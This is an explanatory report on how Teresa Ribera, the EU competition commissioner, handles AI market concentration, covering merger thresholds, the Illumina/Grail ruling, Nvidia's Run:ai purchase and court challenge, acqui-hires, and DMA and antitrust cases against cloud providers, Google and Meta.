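# Teresa Ribera on AI market concentration and Big Tech's deals with AI startups

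## The rules and the AI deals that Ribera took over in December 2024

Teresa Ribera is a Spanish politician who has run competition policy at the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, since December 2024. Her title is Executive Vice-President for a Clean, Just and Competitive Transition, and her term runs to 2029. She came to the post from climate policy. According to the Commission's official profile, *Teresa Ribera*, she took charge of Spain's climate change office in 2004 and became the country's minister for the ecological transition in 2018. In Brussels she oversees merger control, state aid, and the antitrust rules against restrictive agreements and abuse of a dominant position. She is also responsible for enforcing the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law that sets advance rules of conduct for the largest digital platforms. Her work on AI mainly concerns a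 small group of American companies, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Nvidia, that supply much of what AI developers need. These companies have also tied some developers to themselves by investing in them, hiring their staff or buying them.

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, set out Ribera's task in a mission letter in September 2024. Wolters Kluwer's *Mission Impossible?* quotes the letter as asking her to "modernize the EU's competition policy" so that it helps European companies to innovate and compete worldwide. Ribera was to revise the merger guidelines, which explain how the Commission judges whether a merger harms competition, and give more weight in them to resilience, innovation and security. She was also to deal with killer acquisitions, purchases of young companies that remove a possible future competitor, and von der Leyen was concerned here with foreign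 buyers. The first task leans towards leniency for companies that merge to gain scale, the second towards more intervention. The think tank Bruegel (2024) found that von der Leyen had equivocated on whether to weaken enforcement for the sake of large European firms, which left Ribera great latitude. Neither task gave her jurisdiction over more deals. The guidelines cover only how the Commission assesses the mergers it reviews, and Wolters Kluwer noted that von der Leyen had not asked in the letter for changes to the thresholds that determine which mergers those are.

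### The AI stack

The Commission's inquiry into AI markets began under Ribera's predecessor, Margrethe Vestager. In January 2024 the Commission asked for evidence on competition in generative AI and received about 120 contributions, most of them from businesses. Three officials in its competition department drew on these for a policy brief that September, *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds* (Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori, 2024). They wrote in their own names and did not commit the Commission, but they worked in the department that Ribera would take over in December.

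An AI product depends on the layers of the AI stack: energy, chips, cloud computing, data, models, applications and the channels that reach users. Foundation models, in the middle of the stack, are large models that learn from broad data and serve as the base for many products. To develop one, a company needs thousands of specialised chips or cloud access to them, large amounts of good data, and engineers, who are scarce. It then needs to reach customers, who mostly use AI through a phone, office program or search engine owned by another company.

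Google, Amazon and Microsoft operate at several of these layers. They rent out computing power, offer their own models and sell software that uses models, so a startup's supplier may also be its rival. According to Kowalski and colleagues, such a firm could refuse its cloud to competing developers or serve them on worse terms than a favoured partner. It could also squeeze their margins by charging so much for the input that they cannot match its own price for the finished service. Further up, it could tie its model to its search engine or give the model the best place in its online marketplace. Finally, it could eliminate a competitor by buying it or hiring away its key staff.

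These were risks that respondents had raised and the officials thought plausible, not findings against any company, and some of the evidence in the brief suggests they were easing. The wait for an H100, then Nvidia's standard AI chip, had fallen from nearly twelve months at the end of 2023 to three or four, although each chip still cost as much as $30,000 or $40,000. Open models, which outsiders can download and adapt, were lowering the barriers to entry. Small models that run on a phone could weaken the advantage of size, but they also raised a new concern, because a phone maker can preinstall one supplier's model.

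A year later, with Ribera in office, the Commission returned to chips in a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The European Union's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) treats chip markets as a possible bottleneck for new competitors in AI. According to the paper, shortages and the demand for AI had made dominant suppliers' products "almost indispensable", especially graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for training and running models. A supplier in that position can make customers take other products along with the scarce one, or discourage them from dealing with its rivals. The paper cites older cases in which chip makers used such power. Intel paid computer manufacturers to delay or halt products that contained a competitor's processors, and Qualcomm sold chipsets below cost to two key customers to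 eliminate its main competitor. Neither case involved AI, so they make the concern about AI chips credible but prove nothing about today's suppliers. In late 2025 the Commission's own inquiries into cloud and AI chip markets were still preliminary.

### When EU merger law applies

Antitrust law deals with what companies do, while merger law lets the Commission stop a change in the market before it happens, but only for deals that meet two tests. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004 on the control of concentrations between undertakings* (2004), usually known as the Merger Regulation, sets out both tests.

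The first test is a lasting change of control over a business or part of one. The Regulation calls a deal that brings this about a "concentration", as distinct from market concentration, which is a market's dependence on a few firms. Control means the possibility of exercising decisive influence, and Article 3 sets no minimum shareholding for it. A company can gain control through shares or assets, by contract or "by any other means". A minority stake is therefore enough if it comes with decisive rights over the board or its votes, but a far larger investment without such influence is not. Many AI partnerships fail this test. In these deals, a large firm gives an AI developer money or computing power in return for shares, revenue, exclusivity or access to its models, without buying it outright. *AI and EU Merger Control*, an overview by the law firm WilmerHale, gives this as one of two reasons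 why EU merger control misses deals in the sector. The other is the second test, turnover.

The turnover thresholds are sales figures, and they come in two sets. A merger has to meet every condition in one of them.

| Condition | Main set | Alternative set |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide turnover of all the firms together | over €5 billion | over €2.5 billion |
| EU-wide turnover of each of at least two firms | over €250 million | over €100 million |
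| Turnover of all the firms together, by country | no condition | over €100 million in each of at least three member states |
| Turnover of each of at least two firms, by country | no condition | over €25 million in each of at least three of those same states |

Neither set applies if each of the firms makes more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in one and the same member state.

A buyer like Microsoft meets the worldwide sales threshold on its own, but when one large firm takes over one startup, the startup must also have more than €100 million of sales in the EU, even under the alternative set of thresholds. If the buyer takes only part of a business, only that part's sales count on the seller's side. The purchase price does not count. This test suits industries where sales are a fair measure of a company's weight, which makes it a poor fit for AI. Kowalski and colleagues observe that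 many foundation models do not yet earn their full revenue, so their sales may not reflect market power.

A merger that passes both tests needs the Commission's approval before the companies complete it. The Commission must prohibit any such merger that would "significantly impede effective competition". Companies that fail to notify it of a merger risk a fine of up to 10 per cent of their turnover.

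### Article 22 and the Illumina/Grail judgment

A third route by which the Commission can review a merger below the thresholds is a referral under Article 22 of the Regulation. A member state may ask the Commission to examine a merger that affects trade between member states and threatens to affect competition significantly on that state's territory. The state must make the request within 15 working days of the date on which the companies notified it of the merger or otherwise made the merger known. Other states then have 15 working days to join the request, and the Commission has ten more working days to decide whether to accept it. If the Commission does not decide in that time, it is treated as having accepted. The Commission may also invite states to make a request.

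In 2021, under Vestager, the Commission began to use this article to catch killer acquisitions that reached neither the EU thresholds nor any national ones. In the test case, Illumina, an American genetics company, had agreed to buy Grail, which develops blood tests for the early detection of cancer. Grail had no turnover anywhere in the world, but the deal valued it at 7.1 billion dollars, according to Legal Dive. The Commission invited countries to refer the merger because, in its view, Grail's revenue did not reflect its importance as a competitor. France did so, and Belgium, Greece, the Netherlands, Iceland and Norway joined the request, though none of these countries could have reviewed the merger under its own law.

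The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, sided with the Commission in 2022. On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the Commission's decisions to accept the case. It held that a national authority cannot refer a merger that it has no power to examine itself. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024), gives legal certainty as the main ground. Companies must be able to work out easily whether a deal needs review, and by which authority, and the thresholds allow them to do so. The Court also rejected the idea that Article 22 was a general "corrective mechanism" for every merger with significant effects. McNelis, Crofts and Hirst (2024), in *Illumina’s EU court win sees judges stand up for dealmakers’ rights*, read the judgment as a victory for predictability over the Commission's wish to close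 gaps. Article 22 remained in force, but the deals it could cover now depended on national laws.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested 13 billion dollars in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, over several years. OpenAI ran its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft built the models into its own products. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but soon reinstated him. Microsoft then received an observer's seat on the board. The European Commission (2024) announced on 9 January that it was checking whether it could review the investment as a merger.

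Vestager gave the answer in a speech on 28 June 2024, republished by IEU Monitoring (2024). She said that a partnership must not become "a disguise for one partner getting a controlling influence over the other". The legal question was whether Microsoft had acquired lasting control of OpenAI, and the Commission had concluded that it had not. She did not give detailed reasons. The observer's seat was probably easier to assess, because an observer does not vote and so cannot control the board's decisions. OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's computers is a stronger argument for control, since the test in Article 3 includes contracts and the facts as well as shares, but the Commission evidently did not think that it amounted to decisive influence. The Commission did not treat the matter as permanently settled. Vestager spoke of closing a chapter after a thorough review, while Kowalski and colleagues,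 writing that September, called the conclusion preliminary and said that the partnership remained under close scrutiny.

In the same speech Vestager moved the case to antitrust law, which does not require a change of control. The Commission had sent questions to Microsoft, Google, Facebook and TikTok in March, and was now sending a further request about the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, to find out whether "certain exclusivity clauses" could harm competitors. Vestager did not name the clauses. The two companies had presented their arrangement in 2019 as an exclusive computing partnership, and such a term might hurt a rival cloud company by denying it the chance to serve one of the largest buyers of computing power. Microsoft welcomed the finding on control and offered to answer further questions, according to ABC News' *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny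 for Microsoft-OpenAI deal*. Vestager considered most such partnerships good for competition, and her main worry was exclusivity.

Britain has a wider test. Its regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), can act when one company gains "material influence" over another's commercial policy. A minority stake with special consultation rights may be enough, and so may dependence on the investor's supplies or expertise. WilmerHale reports that the CMA did find material influence in the case of Microsoft and OpenAI, but did not investigate further because OpenAI was not selling any products in Britain at the time and the events of 2023 had not raised Microsoft's level of control. So a lower threshold would not by itself have produced a review. Merger review depends on a change in control, and in a partnership that grows by stages, that change may happen before the startup has a product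 on the market.

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft ended up with about 27 per cent of the shares and gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing contracts. The 2024 finding does not automatically apply to the new company, because control depends on the rights and facts at the time. The stake would amount to control under Article 3 only if it gave Microsoft decisive influence, and the loss of the right of first refusal weakened one of the ties between the two companies.

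### Microsoft and Inflection

Microsoft made a different kind of deal, an acqui-hire, with Inflection, an American startup with its own foundation model and a chatbot named Pi. In an acqui-hire, the buyer takes a startup's key staff, often with a licence to its technology, but does not buy the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's employees, including the chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Press reports put the price at about 650 million dollars. Inflection carried on under its old name.

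The Commission nevertheless regarded the deal as a merger. As Kowalski and colleagues explain, it considered that the agreements covered "all assets necessary to transfer Inflection's position" in foundation models and chatbots to Microsoft. Inflection had announced on 19 March 2024 that it would turn to a different business, a studio for AI applications. The deal left one fewer competitor in those two markets, and the Commission called this a structural change that met the definition in Article 3. The article's wording allows for that reading, since it covers parts of a business and control gained by contract. But no court has tested the reading on this deal, and WilmerHale questions how far the Commission can stretch the idea of control. The licence is the weak part of the Commission's argument because Inflection remained free to license the same technology to others, so the argument depends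 heavily on the people who left.

Inflection's sales met neither the EU turnover thresholds nor any national ones. Germany also has a threshold based on the value of a deal, but the German regulator found that Pi had too few users in the country for it to apply. The remaining route was Article 22. Seven member states asked the Commission to take the case, and it had until 19 September 2024 to decide, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission notes withdrawal of Member States’ referral requests* (2024). The judgment in Illumina/Grail came sixteen days before that deadline. Digital Policy Alert's *Closed Referral procedure by EU Member States* records that all seven withdrew their requests and that the Commission took note on 18 September. In June Vestager had promised that acqui-hires would not "slip through our merger control rules" if they amounted to mergers. The Commission considered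 this deal a merger, but nobody in the EU reviewed its effects on competition.

### The routes that remained

Vestager responded to the judgment by saying the Commission would keep accepting referrals that met the legal requirements. In practice this meant relying on states with a call-in power, which lets a national authority review a merger below its normal thresholds. McNelis and colleagues counted eight such states in September 2024: Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Sweden. France and Germany, the EU's two largest economies, were not among them.

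The alternatives all had drawbacks. The Council of the European Union can revise the alternative set of thresholds by qualified majority, but lower figures would require companies to notify many harmless mergers as well, which the Commission had traditionally opposed. National authorities can also challenge a purchase by a dominant company as an abuse, as the Court of Justice confirmed in its 2023 Towercast ruling. WilmerHale considers the bar high, because the deal must leave in the market only companies whose behaviour depends on the dominant one. The DMA helps the Commission learn of deals by requiring gatekeepers, the platforms it covers, to report their purchases in the digital sector whatever the target's turnover. They had reported 25 by March 2025. However, a report does not give the Commission the right to investigate, and it can only pass the information on to national authorities.

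The legality of the call-in route was also unsettled. The Court of Justice had said that a state must be competent to review a merger before it can refer it, but had not addressed whether a discretionary power to call in small deals counts as competence. Such a power leaves companies with much the same uncertainty that the judges had objected to in Illumina/Grail. The question of competence went to the General Court during Ribera's first year, after Italy referred Nvidia's purchase of the software startup Run:ai.

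## 2025: takeovers of startups and the limits of merger review

Ribera first set out her views on competition at a Brussels conference held by the consultancy CRA on 9 December 2024. Ribera (2024), in *Speech by Executive Vice-President Teresa Ribera in the Annual CRA Brussels Conference*, mentioned AI only once, together with big data and digital platforms, as changing how people buy, sell and compete. Most of the speech was about Europe's competitiveness. She wanted the Commission to decide faster, concentrate on the most important cases and "take full account of innovation and future competition" when it assesses mergers. Before taking office, she had said that merger control "must continue to evolve", according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The Future of EU Merger Review Under EVP Ribera* (2024). However, she rejected shielding European companies from competition, calling it a trap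 that would raise prices and weaken the companies.

Considering future competition can make the Commission more lenient, because a merger may fund research that neither company could afford alone, or stricter, because it may remove a startup that would have become a serious rival. Nvidia's purchase of the Israeli startup Run:ai was an early test for Ribera, and an unusual one because the two companies did not compete with each other.

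### Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai

Run:ai makes "orchestration" software for companies that train or run AI models. The software schedules their computing jobs and divides a limited number of GPUs among them, both on premises and in the cloud, so that the companies get more work out of the chips they have. Nvidia had worked with Run:ai since 2020 and agreed to buy it in April 2024, for a reported 700 million dollars, according to Silicon Republic's *Nvidia to make Run:ai open source following acquisition*.

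Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority refers to the Commission the Nvidia-Run:ai acquisition* gives two opposite explanations of the deal. Nvidia might have wanted to make its chips more attractive by adding a useful program, or to kill a technology that lets customers manage with fewer chips. In a killer acquisition, the buyer usually removes a future competitor, which neither explanation describes. Tzanaki, in *Dynamism and Politics in EU Merger Control*, uses the term more broadly, for purchases by large incumbents of small, innovative startups that have competitive potential but have not yet proved themselves.

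Run:ai's revenue was negligible, so the deal met neither the EU turnover thresholds nor the ordinary Italian ones. Italy's competition authority therefore used a call-in power that it has had since 2022. As Wolters Kluwer explains, the power has three conditions:

- The companies did not complete the deal more than six months earlier.
- They meet one of Italy's two national turnover thresholds, or their worldwide turnover exceeds €5 billion.
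- The authority sees concrete risks to competition in Italy, taking into account the effects on small innovative companies.

Under guidance it adopted in February 2024, the authority can call in the purchase of a startup with no sales in Italy, for example because the startup is an important innovator. The companies then have 30 days to notify the deal or face a fine.

On 30 September 2024 Italy asked the Commission to take over the case, less than four weeks after the Illumina/Grail judgment had ended referrals by states that could not review a deal themselves. The Commission, still under Vestager, accepted on 31 October. According to ANSA's *EU to assess Nvidia's acquisition of Run:ai* (2024), the Commission considered that the deal threatened to affect competition significantly in the markets where the two companies were active, and that its experience of related markets made it the best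 authority to review the deal. Nvidia could not complete the purchase until the Commission approved it. McNelis and Boyce (2024), in *EU grab for Nvidia-Run:ai deal opens new avenue to capture 'killer acquisitions'*, thought the decision to take the case might be a turning point in the Commission's approach.

On 10 December nine civil society organisations asked for a full investigation. Their submission, Article 19's *Nvidia / Run:ai* (2024), compares Run:ai to CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for writing programs that run only on its GPUs. The organisations argued that CUDA already made it hard for customers to switch to competing chips, and feared that Run:ai would do the same. They said Nvidia might withhold the software from AMD, Intel and other makers of rival chips, such as Amazon, Google and Meta, which design their own. It might also sell its chips, CUDA and Run:ai as a package that rivals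 could not match. Nvidia had promised to make the software open source, but the organisations did not consider this a safeguard, because a licence can forbid users to develop a competing product and Nvidia could close the software again later.

The Commission approved the deal without conditions on 20 December, at the end of the standard first phase of 25 working days. In its announcement, republished by IEU Monitoring (2024), it agreed with the organisations that Nvidia was probably dominant in the world market for data-centre GPUs. But it found that Nvidia had neither the technical ability nor the incentive to make its GPUs work badly with other companies' orchestration software, because widely used tools ensure that they work together. Run:ai's competitors confirmed this. The Commission was also not worried that Nvidia would make Run:ai's software incompatible with rival chips, because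 Run:ai had no significant position in its market and customers could buy similar software elsewhere or write their own.

Makers of rival chips also had little to lose, at most the prospect of future access to Run:ai. Before the deal it supported only Nvidia's GPUs, according to *Summary of Key Developments*, a bulletin from the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Customers could still get the technology from others, which also weakens the theory that Nvidia wanted to kill it. These alternatives answer the fear of bundling less fully, because a package can still win customers on price or convenience. The Commission did not discuss that risk separately in its announcement.

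Ribera said in a statement that it had been important to check the deal carefully because Nvidia was a leading producer of AI hardware, and that the case "highlights the importance of Member State referrals". She was endorsing a route to review that the Commission had opened under Vestager, even though the review found no problem with this deal.

### Nvidia's court challenge

Although Nvidia had its approval, on 10 January 2025 it asked the General Court to annul the Commission's decision to accept Italy's request. Nvidia probably did so because it expected to make more such deals. Wolters Kluwer lists Nvidia's investments in AI developers including Cohere, Mistral and Runway, and a ruling against the Commission would make it harder to review later purchases of companies like these.

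The Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 10 January 2025* (2025) sets out two pleas. In one, Nvidia argues that the Commission misread Article 22 and contradicted the Illumina/Grail judgment. Nvidia says the article does not cover a deal below both the EU and the national thresholds, which an authority can review only through "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers". It argues that the Commission's reading breaches the principles of legal certainty, proportionality, equal treatment and institutional balance, which requires each EU institution to stay within its powers. Nvidia also relies on the history and purpose of Article 22, and on the rule that courts should interpret exceptions narrowly.

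The other plea is that Italy made its request too late. About five months passed between Nvidia's agreement with Run:ai and Italy's request, so the dispute is presumably about when the 15-working-day period for requesting a referral began.

The Commission reads the same judgment differently. Italy, unlike the states that referred Grail, had the power to review the deal under its own law. In its August 2025 written reply to the European Parliament, *Follow-up to the European Parliament of 8 May 2025 on competition policy* (2025), the Commission stated that national call-in rules enable states to refer cases under Article 22. It also supported states that wanted to introduce such rules.

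Both sides can find support in Illumina/Grail. The Court's emphasis on predictability helps Nvidia, because companies can check the dates and turnover figures in Italy's conditions, but whether a deal poses a concrete risk to competition depends on the authority's judgment. The other side can cite the Court's view, noted by the law firm Weil, that referrals are mainly a way to spare companies several national reviews when the Commission is better placed to act. If a state cannot refer a deal it has called in, companies may face those parallel reviews.

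Chamber of Progress, an American technology lobby, has joined the case on Nvidia's side. Boyce and Crofts (2025), in *Nvidia gets backing from Chamber of Progress in EU court battle*, list nine countries that back the Commission: Norway, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Greece, Spain, France, Latvia and Portugal. Five of them had taken part in the Grail referral. Boyce (2026), in *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in*, reports that the judges at the March 2026 hearing asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in before the Italian courts. The question may matter because, if the call-in stands under Italian law, it is harder to argue that Italy lacked the power to review the deal. The General Court has not yet ruled.

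A ruling for the Commission would confirm that a national call-in can lead to an EU review. If Nvidia wins on the meaning of Article 22, national authorities could still call in small deals but would have to review them themselves. A win on timing alone would have a narrower effect, since states could still refer the deals they call in but would have to do so sooner. None of these results is likely to undo the purchase, which Nvidia completed in December 2024. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice.

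If Ribera lost on Article 22, she would have few options. A practitioners' review of her first year, *A new approach to competition policy* (2025), suggests that she could propose new legislation or leave the scrutiny of small deals largely to national regulators. Weil expects that a defeat would strengthen calls for lower thresholds, or for a revised Article 22 that expressly covers such deals. But Ribera said in November 2025 that merger law would not be reopened (Crofts, 2025, *Ribera fights to safeguard rulebook after first year as EU competition chief*). If she keeps to that, she would have to rely on the national regulators after a defeat.

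### Call-in powers and the objection from business

In April 2025, three months after Nvidia went to court, Ribera called tackling killer acquisitions the "most compelling concern". She wanted to ensure that large companies face scrutiny when they buy startups (Crofts, 2025, *Tackling killer acquisitions is 'most compelling concern,' EU's Ribera says*). She probably made the remark at a roundtable of competition enforcers in Washington that week, where she appeared with Andreas Mundt, the president of Germany's competition authority. Morrison Foerster's *Sights and Sounds from the Antitrust Section's 2025 Spring Meeting* (2025) describes the event.

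In practice the Commission depended on the states for this. It told Parliament in August that it monitored markets for possible killer acquisitions below the thresholds and alerted states when it found one. Early in 2025 three more states were considering call-in powers, according to Weil. The Czech authority had proposed a general call-in power. The Dutch authority was considering one for deals in which one company has a turnover of perhaps €30 million and the other has none. The French authority was consulting on a targeted call-in power and on an alternative that would require companies with significant market power to notify their deals. The alternative would be more predictable, since companies would know in advance that they had to notify.

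The main objection to discretionary call-ins is that they make merger review less predictable. Alan Riley, as summarised by Wolters Kluwer, expects a fragmented and expensive system if each authority has different powers. Companies might notify several authorities to avoid a fine or an order to sell what they had bought. MLex (2025) reported that 19 associations of startups and founders complained in September 2025 that it was unclear when deals involving smaller companies face scrutiny. This uncertainty can also affect investment, because founders and investors often count on selling the company.

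Geoffrey Gray, a member of Ireland's competition authority, defended call-in powers in June 2026. Boyce (2026), in *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*, quotes Gray as calling the powers "pro-business", because Ireland and other countries had introduced them while raising their ordinary thresholds. Ireland had reviewed about 100 mergers the year before, and Gray expected the new thresholds to cut that number by about half. Nine EU states had call-in powers by then and another 12 were due to get them, but apart from Italy, nearly all of the nine had called in only one merger each. Gray said that if Nvidia won, several authorities could review the same deal at different times.

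These figures weaken the complaint about cost more than the complaint about unpredictability. Fewer companies have to notify, but a startup with very little revenue still cannot be sure that no authority will call in its sale. Published criteria like Italy's reduce this uncertainty, and the six-month limit eventually ends it. Riley proposes that the national authorities issue a joint notice on how they will apply Article 22 to killer acquisitions. Ribera has defended referrals in her statement on Run:ai, but the argument that call-ins are good for business is Gray's.

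### Acqui-hires and "killer co-operations"

Call-in powers apply only to mergers, and a company that hires a startup's staff can argue that it has bought nothing. Olivier Guersent, the Commission's top competition official until he retired in the summer of 2025, disagreed. PYMNTS's *EU Steps Up Scrutiny of Big Tech 'Acquihires' in Antitrust Push* (2025) reports that he wanted merger reviews to treat a company's workforce as an asset, not just as a number of individual hires. His argument follows the Commission's reasoning on Microsoft and Inflection, since a young AI company's researchers may be most of what there is to buy. The Commission was encouraging national authorities to use their call-in powers on such deals.

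The argument is harder to apply to two Google deals. In August 2024 Google hired the founders and some researchers of Character.AI, a chatbot company, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Most of the staff stayed, and the chatbot kept running. In July 2025 Google hired the chief executive and part of the research team of Windsurf, a coding-tool company, and again took a non-exclusive licence. Another startup, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf within days.

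Unlike Inflection, Character.AI kept its product and its users, and Google did not take over its position in the chatbot market. The Commission would have a better case if it looked at model development, provided the people who left were the ones who could do that work. The case against the Windsurf deal is weaker still, because the product and the remaining staff went to a different buyer. Even if staff count as an asset, the Commission would have to show that the people who moved amounted to part of a business and not just a valuable team. It would still need a referral from a state with the power to review the deal.

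PYMNTS reports that supporters see acqui-hires as a way out for struggling startups, while critics fear that they bring critical AI skills under the control of a few dominant companies. The legal scholar John F. Coyle regards some, such as Amazon's hiring of the co-founders of the startup Adept, as deliberate attempts to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Under EU law, though, intention matters less than whether control has changed. Guersent was an official about to leave when he made his argument, and Ribera's remark in April was about companies that buy startups, not about hiring.

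Crofts reports that Mundt, Germany's top regulator, also warned in April 2025 of "killer co-operations" between technology companies and AI partners, and said that a recent decision on Microsoft had "broadened" the authority's approach. This was probably the decision on Inflection, where Microsoft escaped a German review because Pi had too few users in the country. The number of users would hardly have mattered unless the authority was willing to treat a combination of hires and a licence as a possible merger. A partnership is harder to fit into merger law than an acqui-hire, because the startup keeps both its staff and its business. The Commission had already concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, even though Microsoft supplied it with money and computing power.

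Parliament had asked the Commission to scrutinise killer acquisitions more closely and to consider making generative AI a separate category of service under the DMA. The Commission took up neither idea in its August reply. It pointed to call-ins and its own monitoring of acquisitions, and said some of the DMA's obligations may already apply when a gatekeeper builds AI into a covered service. It had found no specific gap that its existing powers could not address. The reply is the position of the Commission as a whole, not a personal statement by Ribera.

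### The "innovation shield"

Ribera's main merger policy project in her first year was revising the merger guidelines. According to Wolters Kluwer's *EVP Ribera's Merger Review Policy Takes Shape*, the Commission opened a consultation in May 2025 on subjects including innovation, digitalisation, market power and resilience. The consultation received more than 200 responses.

Ribera told MLex that September that early-stage innovation needed protection and that the guidelines could provide it through an "innovation shield". The shield would set out in advance when deals involving small, innovative companies are unlikely to harm competition. In a report on Europe's economy, the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi had instead proposed an "innovation defence", which would let companies justify a problematic merger by its contribution to future innovation. Ribera offered large companies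 less than Draghi did. She saw some truth in the arguments of industries that wanted to consolidate, but would not give them a "blank check".

The shield could conflict with her concern about killer acquisitions. Startup founders wanted a clear way to sell their companies, and the buyers with the most money are often the large companies whose purchases she wanted to scrutinise. A shield based only on the startup's size would have protected Run:ai's sale to Nvidia, while one also based on the buyer's market power would not have. Ribera did not specify in the interview which kind she had in mind.

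On 9 December 2025 Ribera spoke at the CRA conference again, this time treating AI as a separate topic. According to the organiser's summary (CRA, 2025), she raised possible copyright breaches by AI and pledged to protect publishers and other creators from unfair trading practices and to secure fair competition in AI markets. She also said that the shield would be for startup deals that favour innovation. By then the Commission had announced antitrust investigations, which required neither a merger nor a referral, into whether Google and Meta were using their dominance to favour their own AI services.

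## January to August 2026: scrutiny of the whole AI stack

Three months after the Commission opened the Google and Meta cases, Ribera presented them as part of a wider effort. "We are looking at the entire AI stack," she told the International Conference on Competition in Berlin on 12 March 2026. According to The Deep Dive's *EU Antitrust Watchdog Opens Broad AI Stack Probes*, she meant the applications people use, the models behind them, the training data, and the cloud infrastructure and energy underneath. PYMNTS reported that she feared large companies could "entrench corporate power" across these layers.

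This is a general fear about leveraging, in which a company uses its strength in one market to gain an advantage in another that is still open. The Commission describes the harm more specifically in its cases, but they do not cover every layer of the AI stack.

| Layer | Formal action by August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Energy | none |
| Chips | none |
| Cloud | DMA inquiries into Amazon and Microsoft |
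| Data | antitrust case on Google's use of publishers' and YouTube content |
| Models | none against a developer over its model alone |
| Applications and channels to users | antitrust case on Meta's terms for rival AI assistants on WhatsApp |

Hirst and Crofts (2026), in *AI stack sees EU plot intervention at almost all levels*, took Ribera's claim seriously but saw "notable lacunae". The most striking gap is chips, which the Commission described in 2025 as a possible bottleneck but which are missing from the layers Ribera reportedly listed in Berlin. The formal cases also did not cover AI partnerships. The questions Vestager sent Microsoft in 2024 about its agreement with OpenAI had not led to an announced investigation.

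### Cloud: Amazon and Microsoft

On 18 November 2025 the Commission began examining whether Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure should count as gatekeepers under the DMA. Amazon and Microsoft were already gatekeepers for other services, such as Amazon's online marketplace and Windows. The DMA presumes that a large company is a gatekeeper if its service has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. These thresholds suit consumer platforms better than cloud services, which mostly sell to businesses, but after an inquiry the Commission can designate a service that doesn't meet them.

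On 25 June 2026, the European Commission provisionally found that AWS and Azure were gatekeepers even though neither met the numerical thresholds. TMTPost's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人，亚马逊、微软面临更严格审查* gives the reasoning. AWS and Azure were the largest and second-largest cloud services in the EU, had long held strong positions, and were expensive for customers to leave. AI strengthened these positions because companies now often chose a cloud for its AI tools and partner network, and much of the new business that AI brought in then stayed with the same supplier.

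This last point matters for the partnerships with AI startups because, if customers choose a cloud for its AI tools, a cloud company with early or exclusive access to a popular model can win business for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of its data centres. Amazon has argued that the cloud market is already dynamic and offers plenty of choice, and that gatekeeper rules could raise costs and discourage innovation.

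The Commission confirmed the designations on 8 December 2026. This was the first time it had extended the gatekeeper rules to cloud services, according to Novinky.cz's *Brusel označil nové gatekeepery. Amazon a Microsoft čekají přísnější pravidla* (2026). The companies have six months to comply. For example, they will have to let customers take their data elsewhere and may not make it unreasonably hard to end a contract.

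These duties address lock-in more than the risk, raised by Kowalski and colleagues, that a cloud company will disadvantage competing AI developers. The DMA's duty to give business users fair terms of access covers app stores, search engines and social networks, but not clouds. In a separate inquiry, opened on the same day in November 2025, the Commission is examining whether the DMA's existing duties suit the cloud market. An AI startup that cannot get enough computing power may therefore still need an antitrust case.

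### Data: Google and publishers' content

The Google case, which the Commission opened on 9 December 2025, concerns material Google obtains through its search engine and YouTube. Google uses publishers' pages to write the AI summaries above its search results and the answers in AI Mode, its conversational search service. The Commission suspects that publishers are not properly paid for this and cannot refuse without losing their place in Google Search. Many publishers depend on search for readers, so refusing could hurt them more than the summaries do.

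The YouTube part of the case is similar. People who upload videos must let Google use them without payment for purposes that include training AI models. YouTube's rules forbid other developers from training on the videos.

The Commission is investigating whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and creators, and whether it gives its own models data that competing developers cannot get. Unfair terms could be an abuse even if Google's AI rivals were thriving. For the data issue, the Commission would have to show that the data gives Google an advantage that competitors cannot easily match from other sources.

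Google replied that the case could hold back innovation in a market more competitive than ever. When the case opened, Google already let publishers keep their pages out of the training of some Gemini models, but this setting did not remove the pages from the AI summaries in search, which publishers feared would reduce their readership. The Commission has not reached a final decision, and EU antitrust law sets no deadline for one. A decision would not settle whether Google's use of the material infringes copyright.

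### Channels: Meta and WhatsApp

In October 2025 Meta changed the terms on which companies can use WhatsApp's business tools. An airline could still use AI to answer customers' questions, but a company whose main product was an AI assistant could no longer offer it on WhatsApp. The ban took effect for existing services on 15 January 2026. OpenAI, which said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT through WhatsApp, withdrew it from the app, while Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained.

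In July 2025, Italy's competition authority began investigating how Meta had added Meta AI to WhatsApp, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy. The Commission opened its own case that month for the rest of the European Economic Area, and in February 2026 it told Meta that it intended to impose interim measures.

The Commission provisionally found that Meta was probably dominant in consumer messaging apps and was abusing that position by shutting out competing assistants. WhatsApp lets a developer reach people in an app they already open every day, without persuading them to install another one. If only Meta AI has this advantage, it can gain users and learn from their conversations while its competitors look for other ways to reach people. An ordinary investigation can take years, and smaller competitors might have left the market before it finished.

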